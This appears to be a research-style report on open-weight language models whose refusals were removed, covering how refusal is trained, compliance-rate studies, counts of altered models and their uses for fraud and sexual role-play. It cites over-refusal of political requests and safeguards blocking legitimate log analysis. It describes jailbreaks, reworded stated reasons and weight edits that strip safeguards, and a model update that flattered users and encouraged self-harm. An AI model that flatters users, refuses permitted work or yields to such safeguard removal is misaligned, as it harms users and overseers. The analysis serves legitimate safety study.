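# Sexual, violent and fraudulent output from language models whose refusals have been removed: the harms and who bears them

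## What refusals do, and what changes when they are removed

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train most of the models they offer the public to decline requests they judge harmful, such as a request for sexual writing about a child or for a convincing scam letter. This trained tendency is called refusal behaviour. Some developers let anyone download their models, and people who do so can remove the refusals. The altered model then writes sexual, violent and fraudulent material that the original would have declined to write.

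This report covers sexual, violent and fraudulent material. It includes malware and weapons of mass destruction only where a study counts them together with sexual, violent or fraudulent requests. It leaves out image generators that contain no language model, because they are a separate technology with their own safeguards.

### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models learn most of their core knowledge during this stage. A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text it receives, because nobody has yet trained it to decline.

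Developers then teach the model to refuse, using sample answers that people write and people's judgments of the model's own answers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the main method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators rate the model's outputs and further training makes it produce more of the kind they rate well. If annotators prefer a polite "no" to a working scam letter, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests. Developers also attack their own models with trick wording and train them to resist it. These methods are imperfect because annotators make mistakes and disagree, and new attacks still work on the latest models.

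Refusal is a learned behaviour, stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, taught refusal to three small models in three ways: with sample answers, with sample answers that also reason through the safety decision, and with training on which answers people prefer. The way refusal worked internally changed with the method. No method kept refusal from depending on a few fragile components while also preserving the model's general abilities and leaving refusal correctable with small edits.

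The wording of a refusal can look mechanical. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study that sorts refusals by type, found that 72% of 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and give reasons. A reply can also open with a refusal and then supply the content in full, which *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on a benchmark from the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, calls "hedged compliance".

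Developers decide what a model declines. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the *Model Spec* (2025), which covers requests the model should turn down "even when it's technically capable of doing so". In the October 2025 edition, sexual content involving minors is the only category that the model must not produce in any context. The model also should not give detailed steps for illicit or dangerous acts, though it may translate or summarise such text if the user supplies it. Whether it may produce erotica or extreme gore depends on the setting, with exceptions for art, news, history and science. In one example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline the forgery and offer help with appealing the insurer's decision.

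Models also refuse requests that few people would call harmful. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested requests for flyers and poems critical of governments. On average, models refused 14% of them when the government was in a permissive jurisdiction and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. This is part of the case for models without refusals. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 story from the US radio network NPR, the developer of a tool for removing refusals objects that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. Other people in the story point to practical uses such as security research, catching criminals, and police simulations of possible attacks, so seeking out a model without refusals does not by itself show an intent to do harm.

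### The safeguards around a hosted service

Most people use language models through a hosted service, where the model runs on a company's computers and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company can add several protections outside the model. Bengio and colleagues list filters that check what users type and what the model writes, monitoring of users for signs of malicious use, and ending service to those who show them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also separates the model, which its behaviour rules describe, from the product around it, which has further layers including monitoring and policy enforcement.

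A user who gets no answer may not know which layer stopped it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used a language model to label examples of refusals, and for a few examples about weapons, violent crime and similar subjects, the result was a block from the provider's content filter instead of a label. The filter reacted to the text even though the classification task was harmless.

The two kinds of protection also rely on different information. A model has little information beyond the current conversation, and OpenAI says that this rarely covers the user's full situation or what will happen to the answer. A company with logs can notice that one account has asked for four hundred variations on the same letter from a bank, even if each request looks innocent on its own. The company can then act against the user by closing the account, while a refusal only blocks a single answer.

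### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. People remove the model's refusals by training it further or by editing the weights directly.

Because the change is in the weights, it is permanent and applies to every user, with no special wording needed in the prompt. The altered model is also a file that can be copied. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that modifying a model once can put a version with weakened safeguards in the hands of many people. The skill needed to strip a model is therefore a poor guide to how many people can use one, since most of them never have to do it themselves.

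A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI returned to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI delayed that release for extra safety tests, trained the model for malicious tasks to see how harmful it could become, and concluded that it posed no substantially greater danger than models already available. Hundreds of versions without refusals have appeared since.

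The protections outside the model are lost as well. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, and Casper and colleagues call such filters valuable, but a user who runs the model can leave the filter off. A copy on a personal computer also doesn't need an internet connection. *Guardrails Under Test* lists what is missing in that case: the account, the logs, the content filter, the terms of service and any provider able to cut the user off.

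An open-weight model can also run on a company's servers, and that company can then filter and log like any other host. The largest models are too large to run on home hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* predicts that misuse of these will come mainly from well-resourced actors, while *Guardrails Under Test* treats size as a logistical problem that disappears once somebody with enough computers offers the public a version without refusals. Size matters little for sexual stories or scam letters, because much smaller models write both, and many of them run on an ordinary computer.

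Private use also makes research harder. Hosted companies can study their logs and publish what they find about abuse. Nobody holds such logs for models on private machines, so what is known about their use comes from indirect traces such as downloads, forum posts, court cases and the apps that people build on the models. Each of these reflects only some of that use, and it is hard to say how much.

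### Willingness and ability

*Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes between whether a model has dangerous knowledge and whether it will share it. A model's ability sets the upper limit on what it can contribute to a harm, and its refusals determine how much of that ability a given user gets. Removing the refusals makes the model more willing to help but adds no knowledge or skill. For example, a model that writes poor Portuguese may now agree to write scam letters in Portuguese, but they will be poorly written.

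Removing refusals can make a model less capable. *Guardrails Under Test* warns of measurable losses in performance, especially in the largest models, where the outcome is uncertain. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a survey of publicly available altered models, concludes from earlier research that there is no substantial drop on general tasks. Both may be right, since the models altered vary widely in size and the people altering them vary in care. In either case, the original model's ability is a reasonable guide to the most that the altered version can do.

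Training on harmful text is an exception. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, distinguishes training that merely leaves refusals out from training on harmful text, which aims to make a model better at producing malicious content. Such text can add skill, or at least fluency in a genre that the original model knew poorly. The resulting model differs from its parent in ability as well as willingness, and the label "uncensored" does not indicate the difference in ability.

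Researchers usually measure refusals by the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers rather than refuses. A high rate shows that the model will answer such requests, but not whether the answers are correct, whether they would work, or whether the user could have found the same information with a search engine.

### Four sources of harmful output

Disturbing AI text can come about in four different ways, though news reports often attribute all of it to "uncensored AI". A harmless request is enough to tell the four apart, such as one for an explicit love scene between two adults on a train. OpenAI's rules include a nearly identical request as an example, and the recommended answer is a story that keeps the tension but leaves out the explicit detail.

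Suppose a third party has removed the refusals that a developer trained into an open-weight model. When a user plainly asks for the explicit scene, the model writes it, and the developer will probably never learn of the request.

Many unaltered models also produce harmful output because they never had refusals to remove. Some come straight from pretraining, and others had a second stage of training that taught them to be helpful and little else. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an unaltered official release from the French company Mistral, answered roughly 70% of clearly harmful test requests. The term "uncensored model" covers both these models and those whose refusals were removed, and studies often count them together. Lin and colleagues combine them, and the most downloaded model in their count is an unaltered original release, so their total does not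 measure how far the removal of refusals has spread.

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a user who gets an explicit scene this way will get the toned-down version again when asking plainly in a new conversation. On a hosted service, the company may also notice the jailbreak and train the model against it. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* treats this as the main difference from altered weights, which no provider can patch.

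A hosted service may also produce the scene, either because its policy permits it or because the service fails to enforce a policy against it. A company may decide that explicit fiction for adults is acceptable, and OpenAI wrote in its 2025 rules that it was exploring how to allow this. In either case, the company keeps user accounts, could change its filters and can answer to a regulator.

Real cases can fall under more than one of these descriptions. Lin and colleagues found dozens of web applications that run on uncensored models, many of them for erotic role-play, in which the model speaks as a character and the user steers the story. These apps are hosted services whose operators could log users' activity and ban them, but the operators have chosen models that will not refuse. Often there is too little evidence to classify a case. NPR reported that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed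 to have researched an attack with an "uncensored" AI. That could mean a model whose refusals had been removed, a model that never refused in the first place, or a permissive website, and the claim may be false.

Added harm from removing refusals is harm that would not have happened if people had only other tools. Popular chatbots with their safeguards in place have already served people who were planning mass violence or producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to the same NPR story. A fraudulent letter is therefore not added harm just because it came from a model without refusals, since its sender might have got much the same letter from a jailbroken chatbot or a careless service, or written it unaided.

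## Which requests models answer once refusals are gone

Uncensored models answer some kinds of harmful request more often than others. Lin and colleagues ran a large comparison to check that the models their survey had labelled uncensored really were. Those models answered nearly four in five requests for help with fraud, but only two in five for adult content. The comparison's design makes it hard to tell how much of this difference comes from removing refusals.

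### A test by type of harm

The researchers gave the same 55 prompts to 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones, meaning models with working safety training. They took five prompts from each of 11 categories in CatQA, a published set of harmful questions based on the uses that companies such as OpenAI and Meta prohibit.

For the compliance rate, a program searched each answer for 227 phrases that models use when they refuse, and counted the answer as compliance if it contained none of them. For harmfulness, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each scored the answers from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The table shows the categories closest to sexual, violent and fraudulent material, with GPT-4o's scores.

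| Category | Ordinary models: compliance | Uncensored models: compliance | Difference in points | Harmfulness score, ordinary / uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 25.00% | 78.57% | 53.57 | 1.92 / 4.47 |
| Child abuse | 20.71% | 66.19% | 45.48 | 1.59 / 3.83 |
| Physical harm | 22.14% | 67.62% | 45.48 | 1.66 / 3.77 |
| Hate, insult and violence | 19.29% | 53.33% | 34.04 | 1.99 / 4.47 |
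| Adult content | 15.00% | 39.76% | 24.76 | 1.87 / 3.79 |
| All 11 categories | 23.12% | 69.29% | 46.17 | 1.94 / 4.24 |

Uncensored models complied more often in every category, and both judges rated their answers as far more harmful. These models still refused about three requests in ten, as measured by the phrase count.

Malware had the highest rate, at 89%. The categories are broad, however. The child abuse category does not separate sexual abuse from other abuse, or advice from stories, so its 66% is not the rate at which models produce CSAM. The overall figure also includes requests for political campaign material and personal financial advice, which companies restrict but many people would consider harmless.

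### How much the missing refusals add

At the rates in the table, ordinary models would answer 25 of every 100 requests for help with fraud, and uncensored models would answer about 79. Removing refusals therefore accounts for at most about 54 of the 79 answers.

The figure of 54 is an upper limit because it counts the whole gap between the two groups as the effect of refusals. The groups are not the same models before and after alteration, and they differ in other ways. Lin and colleagues sampled 48 uncensored models, 12 for each of four ways of making one, and then added the models they were built from. So 36 of the 84 uncensored models they tested must be parent models that were themselves uncensored, and some of those may never have had refusals to remove. Other uncensored models had extra training on harmful text, and one of these answered 51 of the 55 prompts.

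The test also gave ordinary models only one chance to answer each prompt, whereas a real user can try again after a refusal. *Guardrails Under Test* reports a trial in which compliance with terrorism-related requests rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed only the stated reason for asking. If some of the 75 fraud requests that ordinary models refused would have succeeded on a second attempt, removing the refusals added fewer than 54 answers. The number would be lower still if the fraudster could have managed with other tools.

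This ceiling applies only to the number of answers from these models. Removing refusals can add more answers from a model that refused more reliably to begin with.

### Other tests and newer models

The gap for fraud was wider in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 prompts. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of all requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. One group of prompts asked for harmful instructions, including scripts for phishing, in which a fraudster poses as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money. The altered models complied with more than 75% of these, and the unaltered ones with almost none. Subtracting the unaltered models' rate from the altered models' rate, as before, gives an upper limit of at least 75 answers in 100, compared with 54 in the test by Lin and colleagues.

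Most of that disagreement comes from the ordinary models, since the uncensored ones behaved much alike in the two tests. Ordinary models varied widely in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, where one from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 39% of all prompts and the other four complied with 18% or fewer. Size made no consistent difference among the altered models, and some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion. The study had no separate category for sexual content, so it cannot confirm the low rate for adult content that Lin and colleagues found.

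*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) cites a study that tested GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026, before and after it was altered to remove refusals. The original refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the altered version refused between 2% and 12%. Both versions came from the same model, so differences between models cannot explain the drop of at least 78 percentage points.

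*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about cyberattacks and comes from Anthropic, which sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. In simulated tests, the researchers got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, depending on the technique. According to Vonk, a simple jailbreak worked in 64% of attempts and altering the weights worked in 100%. For those requests, altering the weights added 36 percentage points to the success rate a user could already get through wording alone. The gain would look much larger compared with a plain request, which the original model refused.

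The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test of the previous version, GLM-5.2, by the non-profit SaferAI. The unaltered model refused none of the tasks on cyberattacks and potentially dangerous biology, so removing its refusals could not have increased its compliance on those tasks.

In the terrorism trial in *Guardrails Under Test*, two models without refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Together, these 2026 results suggest that refusals can still be removed almost completely from recent models. None of the figures separates fraud or sexual content from other requests, so they do not show whether newer models would produce the same ranking as the table.

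### What a compliance rate misses

Searching for refusal phrases is a crude way to detect compliance. If a model repeats the question, goes off topic or produces gibberish, the search counts its answer as compliance because it contains no refusal. In the terrorism trial, 15% of all responses were hedged compliance, and a phrase search would probably have miscounted many of them as refusals.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tested a model straight after pretraining on 200 unsafe prompts. A classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, labeled 62% of the unrefused answers harmful. That figure overstates how many were actually harmful, because the label also covered answers that only began to comply or merely repeated the request.

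*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) used two classifiers to judge the answers models gave when they didn't refuse, both before and after their refusals were removed. The models included recent ones from Google and Alibaba. The first classifier judged similar shares harmful, 79.0% of the original models' answers and 75.1% of the altered models'. The second judged 29.6% of the original models' answers harmful and 55.8% of the altered models', which is nearly twice the share. The two classifiers therefore disagreed far more about the original models than about the altered ones.

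These shares give a rough idea of how much the gap in the fraud example might shrink. If they applied to the 79 answers from uncensored models and the 25 from ordinary ones, the first classifier would label about 59 and 20 of them harmful, and the second about 44 and 7. Either way, the gap would be under 40 in 100 instead of 54. The models and prompts were different, so this is an illustration and not a corrected estimate.

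The language models used to judge answers also make mistakes. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* compared several models' labels with its author's hand labels for 300 answers. On whether an answer complied, Llama-3.3-70B agreed with the author 68.3% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 99.7% of the time, and the study used GPT-5 as its judge. Lin and colleagues used the same Llama model as one of their two judges, but to score answers from 1 to 5, so the error rate does not directly apply. Their two judges gave uncensored models similar average scores, 4.24 and 4.18, but both could be too generous.

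Even a perfect judge could score only how harmful an answer's text looks, so a clumsy scam letter with an obviously criminal purpose may score higher than a subtle one that works.

The age and size of the models also limit the results. Lin and colleagues collected their data up to July 2025, and the oldest uncensored models in their survey date from March 2022. The most common model size in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* was about 8 billion parameters, which is small enough for a home computer, whereas GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware. Newer models write better, so their compliant answers are likely to be more useful than those from 2022. A compliance rate counts both equally, so it can stay flat for years while the answers improve.

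### Why adult content scored lowest

The low rate for adult content is surprising, since erotic role-play is one of the main uses of uncensored models. If these models really declined three in five sexual requests, they would be poorly suited to it. Lin and colleagues do not explain the result, which could have several causes.

Differences between categories may partly reflect chance in the choice of prompts. Each category had only five, so a single prompt that every model refused would lower that category's answer rate by 20 percentage points. The prompts also came from a set of harmful questions, which may have little in common with the way people ask for sexual stories.

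The phrase search may also have miscounted refusals. A character in a love scene may well apologise or say "I can't", and the search could mistake this dialogue for the model declining. Scam instructions contain less dialogue, so they would cause fewer of these errors.

The harmfulness scores offer some support for this explanation. Uncensored models were counted as complying with 39.76% of the adult requests, and GPT-4o gave their answers an average score of 3.79. If that average includes refusals and each real refusal scored 1, it could be at most 2.59, even with every other answer scoring the maximum of 5. On those assumptions, many of the responses counted as refusals contained harmful material, and the true compliance rate for adult content was well above 40%.

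The average may instead leave refusals out. In that case, the low rate for adult content could be genuine, and ordinary models' 25 answers to fraud requests, which average 1.92, would be mostly harmless. The gap in harmful answers could then exceed 54 in 100, even though the gap in all answers does not. The published averages fit either reading.

Some refusals may also survive the alteration. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found the smallest rise in compliance for requests involving bias and stereotypes, and suggested that the people who alter models may not prioritize such requests. The same could be true of some sexual requests, particularly in models that people altered for hacking or crime. A shortage of sexual text in a model's original training is a less convincing explanation, because it would make the model write badly, and the phrase search would still count bad writing as compliance.

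The 40% is weak evidence that it is harder to get models to answer sexual requests than others, because it averages models made for many purposes. Models made for erotic fiction may behave quite differently.

### What removal costs in general ability

The measured loss of general ability is mostly small. Across 42 altered models, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* found average changes in general ability ranging from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Models whose predictions differed more from the original's tended to lose more. According to Vonk, the altered GLM-5.3 did no worse than the original on science questions.

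Outright failures are also uncommon. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, 2.6% of the altered models' answers were nonsense, such as endlessly repeated words, and another 0.6% were errors, such as empty replies. The unaltered models produced neither. Such failures barely hinder a person who wants a scam letter, because they can ask again. They matter more in an automated system that sends messages without anyone reading them first.

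Removing refusals can also cause changes that test scores don't show. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and altered models on a series of economic decisions. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove, yet the altered models decided differently. The altered version of Google's Gemma also expressed less confidence than the original, while the altered version of Alibaba's Qwen expressed more. Worse instruction-following did not explain the differences, and none of the models showed any real economic skill.

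These side effects make an altered model's behavior harder to predict, even on harmless tasks. Someone who builds a companion app on one cannot assume that it will always behave like the original in conversations where the original would have answered.

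## How many such models exist and what people use them for

Thousands of uncensored models are publicly available, and most of them are compressed copies of others. They are fairly easy to count because their makers publish them openly. Finding out what people do with them is much harder, because researchers can study public services and software projects, but private use leaves almost no trace.

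### Two counts of the supply

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, a website where developers publish AI models and datasets, for models whose makers had deliberately removed the refusals. It found 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, as well as 8,164 compressed copies, which store a model's weights less precisely so that the model can run on an ordinary computer.

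The searches returned 17,727 candidates, and GPT-5 labeled them, rejecting about 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked its labels by hand, so the error rate is unknown. 10a Labs also counted pages on the site rather than distinct sets of weights, so a model that its maker published twice counts twice.

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models on the same site up to July 2025. They used a program to classify each model based on its description, the models it was built from and its training data.

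| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Publication dates | January 2024 to March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
| What counts | Someone deliberately removed the refusals | The model lacks refusals for any reason |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 |
| Other models | 4,018 | 2,951 |
| All models | 12,182 | 11,598 |

In the 10a Labs column, the other models are the 3,471 originals and 547 blends of uncensored models with other models. The two totals are close only by coincidence, because the counts use different criteria. For example, an official Mistral release that never refused much belongs in the count by Lin and colleagues but not in the 10a Labs count. Only the 10a Labs figure indicates how often people remove refusals, and neither figure measures how many people use the models.

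This difference greatly affects download figures. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. Roughly 73 million of those, or two in five, were of seven original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI. Nobody had removed refusals from these seven, and many people who downloaded them probably had no interest in avoiding refusals.

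The supply of altered models has grown quickly. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a new tool had automated the work. Michigan Public reports that one common type of altered model grew from about 600 on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026. The site hosts over 2 million AI models, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator. The 12,182 altered models in the 10a Labs count would be only about 0.6% of that.

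### Why copies outlast the original

A compressed copy contains a complete set of weights, so it works without the original. If Hugging Face deletes the original, copies remain under other people's accounts, on other websites and on private computers.

10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but some makers' models are copied far more. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 originals, or more than nine for each. Makers and copiers are mostly different people, and only 24% of makers also published copies. A maker who deletes a model therefore has no control over most of its copies.

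Copying these models is much more concentrated than making them. Three accounts produced 52% of the copies, whereas at least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of those published only one. 10a Labs concludes that action against a few copiers would reduce availability more than similar action against makers. This is plausible for new models, which many people cannot run until someone compresses them. Such action would not recall older copies, though, and the researchers did not test whether other accounts would take over the copying. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from the site after they collected their data. They report that its models remain available as copies elsewhere, but do not say how many.

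Models also spread between websites. Lin and colleagues found 33% of their 11,598 models on five other hosting platforms. Image models have also spread this way. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users moved thousands of them to Hugging Face after another site banned them.

### What people build with them

Makers' descriptions of their models give a rough idea of the intended uses. Lin and colleagues searched the descriptions for keywords and linked 3,446 models to sexual role-play, 2,369 to explicit stories, 832 to violent content and 413 to offensive cybersecurity. Some models fell into more than one group. None of the study's ten categories covers fraud, but people may still use the models for it. A general model can write a scam letter without special training, and its maker has good reason not to advertise it for crime.

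10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a website for sharing program code, that use or recommend an uncensored model. Of these, 37% are general chatbots, 16% are cybersecurity tools and 16% process documents. Only 92, about 6%, are for sexual role-play or stories. These attract little attention, averaging 3.7 stars, the site's equivalent of bookmarks.

A language model labelled 411 of the projects, or 25%, explicitly malicious. The label covered designs for hacking, fraud and malware, as well as content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. The model labelled the rest ambiguous, and there was no category for harmless projects. Nobody checked these labels by hand either. The study does not break the 411 down by type, but it lists 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators, so even if all of those were malicious, at least 145 of the 411 must be of other types.

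In the smaller survey by Lin and colleagues, human reviewers judged most of the 229 GitHub projects built on uncensored models benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or explicit stories, which Lin and colleagues class as malicious without separating lawful fiction for adults from illegal material. The 25% and 6% figures therefore rest on different definitions, and neither reliably estimates how many projects are meant for crime.

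Sexual role-play is much more common among public websites. Lin and colleagues identified 52 that run on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 explicit stories, with some offering more than one. The share offering role-play is high partly because two of the seven directories the researchers searched list only sexual chatbots. They could identify the models behind only 65 of the 188 likely services they started with. Of the 52 sites, 71% also offered ordinary or closed models, so a story written on one of them may have come from a model that still had its refusals.

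The same researchers searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mention uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, including commercial chatbots aimed at criminals, and in the others users explained how to build a private alternative. The main purposes were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. The true number of listings is probably higher, because the search relied on the names of particular models and would have missed a post that mentioned only "an uncensored AI".

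### How much open-weight use is role-play

A count of projects does not show how much people use them. Some of the best data on use come from OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that role-play made up about 52% of the text that open-weight models processed there between May and November 2025, followed by programming at roughly 15% to 20%.

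The role-play category combines adult content with role-playing games and other creative dialogue, so the 52% is not the share of sexual use. The figure also covers open-weight models in general, and the most heavily used came from large developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba rather than from people who remove refusals.

A program assigned the labels after reading up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. It sampled about 0.25% of prompts, all from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. People who wanted to keep their prompts private had a reason not to agree. The study also measures the amount of text rather than the number of people, so one long role-play conversation counts for more than many short questions.

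Many people also role-play with closed models, which handled about 70% of role-play text on OpenRouter in May 2025 and about 42% late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open models attract role-players because content filters often constrain them less. They also mention lower cost and easier customisation, so the shift to open models does not by itself show that users were trying to escape refusals.

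The mix has probably changed since then. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open-weight models grew from a small fraction of OpenRouter's traffic in March 2026 to more than half by July. Role-play made up only about a third of the text that Chinese models processed in the 2025 data. The 52% is therefore best read as a figure for one platform in 2025.

### What each kind of evidence can show

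Published descriptions cover thousands of models and projects, so they are the best guide to what makers offer, but they don't show whether anyone uses what is offered. Makers who want attention may exaggerate how unrestricted their models are, and those who cater to criminals may write very little.

Leaked prompts, such as those reported in 404 Media's *Hacked 'AI Girlfriend' Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*, show what people asked for when they thought their requests were private. But a leak covers only one hosted service, and a prompt alone doesn't show what the model wrote in reply.

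Forum posts can reveal a criminal purpose that a public description would hide. Michigan Public describes an exchange on a cybercrime forum in which one user wanted to make scam calls with AI and another recommended a tool for removing refusals. The exchange shows what the first user intended, but not that anyone made a call. Sellers on these forums also have a reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

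Prosecutions can provide firmer evidence, because investigators may be able to examine a suspect's computer and connect a person, a model and a victim. But they cover only people whom the police have caught, often long after the crime. Even then, a fraud charge doesn't usually depend on which program wrote a fraudulent letter, so a court may not need to establish whether the model had refusals.

These traces cannot be scaled up to a total for private use, because a download may be the last event that anyone can record. The person may then use the model every day, delete it or pass it on to friends without changing the download count. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people run small models on their own machines more often than large ones, so OpenRouter's figures miss much of the use of small models. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which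 is small enough to run on many laptops.

Reports from victims can't establish how many people these models have harmed. Someone who loses money to a scam can report the loss, but usually can't tell whether an altered model, an ordinary chatbot or a person wrote the message. The subject of a sexual story may never learn that it exists. The lack of a count is therefore not evidence of either few or many victims.

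### Lawful uses

Fiction is probably one of the main lawful uses, given how much people use OpenRouter for role-play. Sexually explicit stories about adults are legal in many countries, and a crime or horror writer may want a scene that an ordinary model would soften or refuse to write.

Security specialists need to imitate attackers to test their defences. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) describes a company that sells access to an altered GLM-5.3 for such testing. The company runs the model itself and does not release the altered weights, so it could cut off customers who abuse the model.

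People who build content filters need examples of what the filters should catch. Lin and colleagues built a benchmark for future research from the answers of the uncensored models they tested. The ordinary models in their test refused about three-quarters of the same prompts, so they would have supplied far less material.

Needless refusals can also hinder urgent work. In July 2026, Hugging Face detected that an attacker using an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), the company asked leading commercial models to help analyse its logs, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then used GLM-5.2, the unaltered model that refused none of the cyberattack tasks in SaferAI's test. Hugging Face didn't need to remove a model's refusals, because a less restrictive model was already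 available.

Most lawful uses require removing only some refusals. A novelist doesn't need a model that writes working scam letters, but removing the refusals that block fiction tends to affect those that block fraud too.

### The argument over who decides

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose tool automates the removal of refusals, objects to a few companies deciding what people may write with AI. He told NPR that a model processes and retrieves information much as a search engine does, and that criminals use models because models are tools. He also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this will "lock in power structure forever".

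The Oversight Board's tests give these concerns some support, since models refused more often to criticise restrictive governments than permissive ones. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* also argues that open development spreads power and lets more people build AI that reflects their own needs and values, but it acknowledges that openness leaves less control over risks.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some altered models respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful encouragement, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. This is a reason to doubt the comparison with a search engine, which lists results without praising the plan.

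Other critics are more concerned about scale. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). Weidmann responds in the same article that removal merely "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't mean that anyone will misuse it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped lead to a common removal method, says he feels "a bit torn".

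Weidmann's case is strongest for lawful writing that companies would rather avoid, such as political satire and explicit fiction about adults. It is weaker for material that the law, and not just a company, prohibits whoever writes it. Woodward's point about scale is also sound, since most people who use an altered model never have to alter one themselves. The available evidence on use does not show how much added harm results.

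### How hosting platforms apply their rules

Hugging Face prohibits some content and uses, but in practice it does not ban a model just for lacking refusals. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a third-party summary, the rules forbid all sexual material involving minors. Users must also take steps to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate such material or pro-terrorist content. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas notes that the company may restrict a model case by case even if the model breaks no listed rule.

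A strict reading of the duty to reduce risk could rule out many altered models, since removing refusals removes a safeguard against this kind of misuse. The site does not appear to apply the duty that way. In July 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that their safeguards were gone, and many were still there in November.

The policy also forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Removing refusals may make a model comply with requests for both, but doesn't prove that its maker designed it for either. In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered GLM-5.3 that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks. In November, the same maker still had another altered version on the site, and other makers were openly advertising models for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed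 one and not the others. A rule about purpose is also easy to evade, because a maker can rewrite a model's description without changing the weights.

Lin and colleagues noted in 2025 that Hugging Face acted on uncensored models only after users had reported them. About 17% of the models in their survey carried a label warning that they were not for all audiences. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that the company had removed some image tools after earlier press investigations, but that most of the users involved still appeared to have accounts.

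Lin and colleagues sent their findings to Hugging Face and the five sites that hosted copies, and two of the smaller sites responded by promising to improve their services. Weidmann was working to keep his tool available in case platforms remove altered models, according to the NPR story that Michigan Public republished. Stricter rules are therefore unlikely to eliminate the supply, but they could make ready-made models harder to find for people who cannot remove refusals themselves.

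## Sexual stories and role-play

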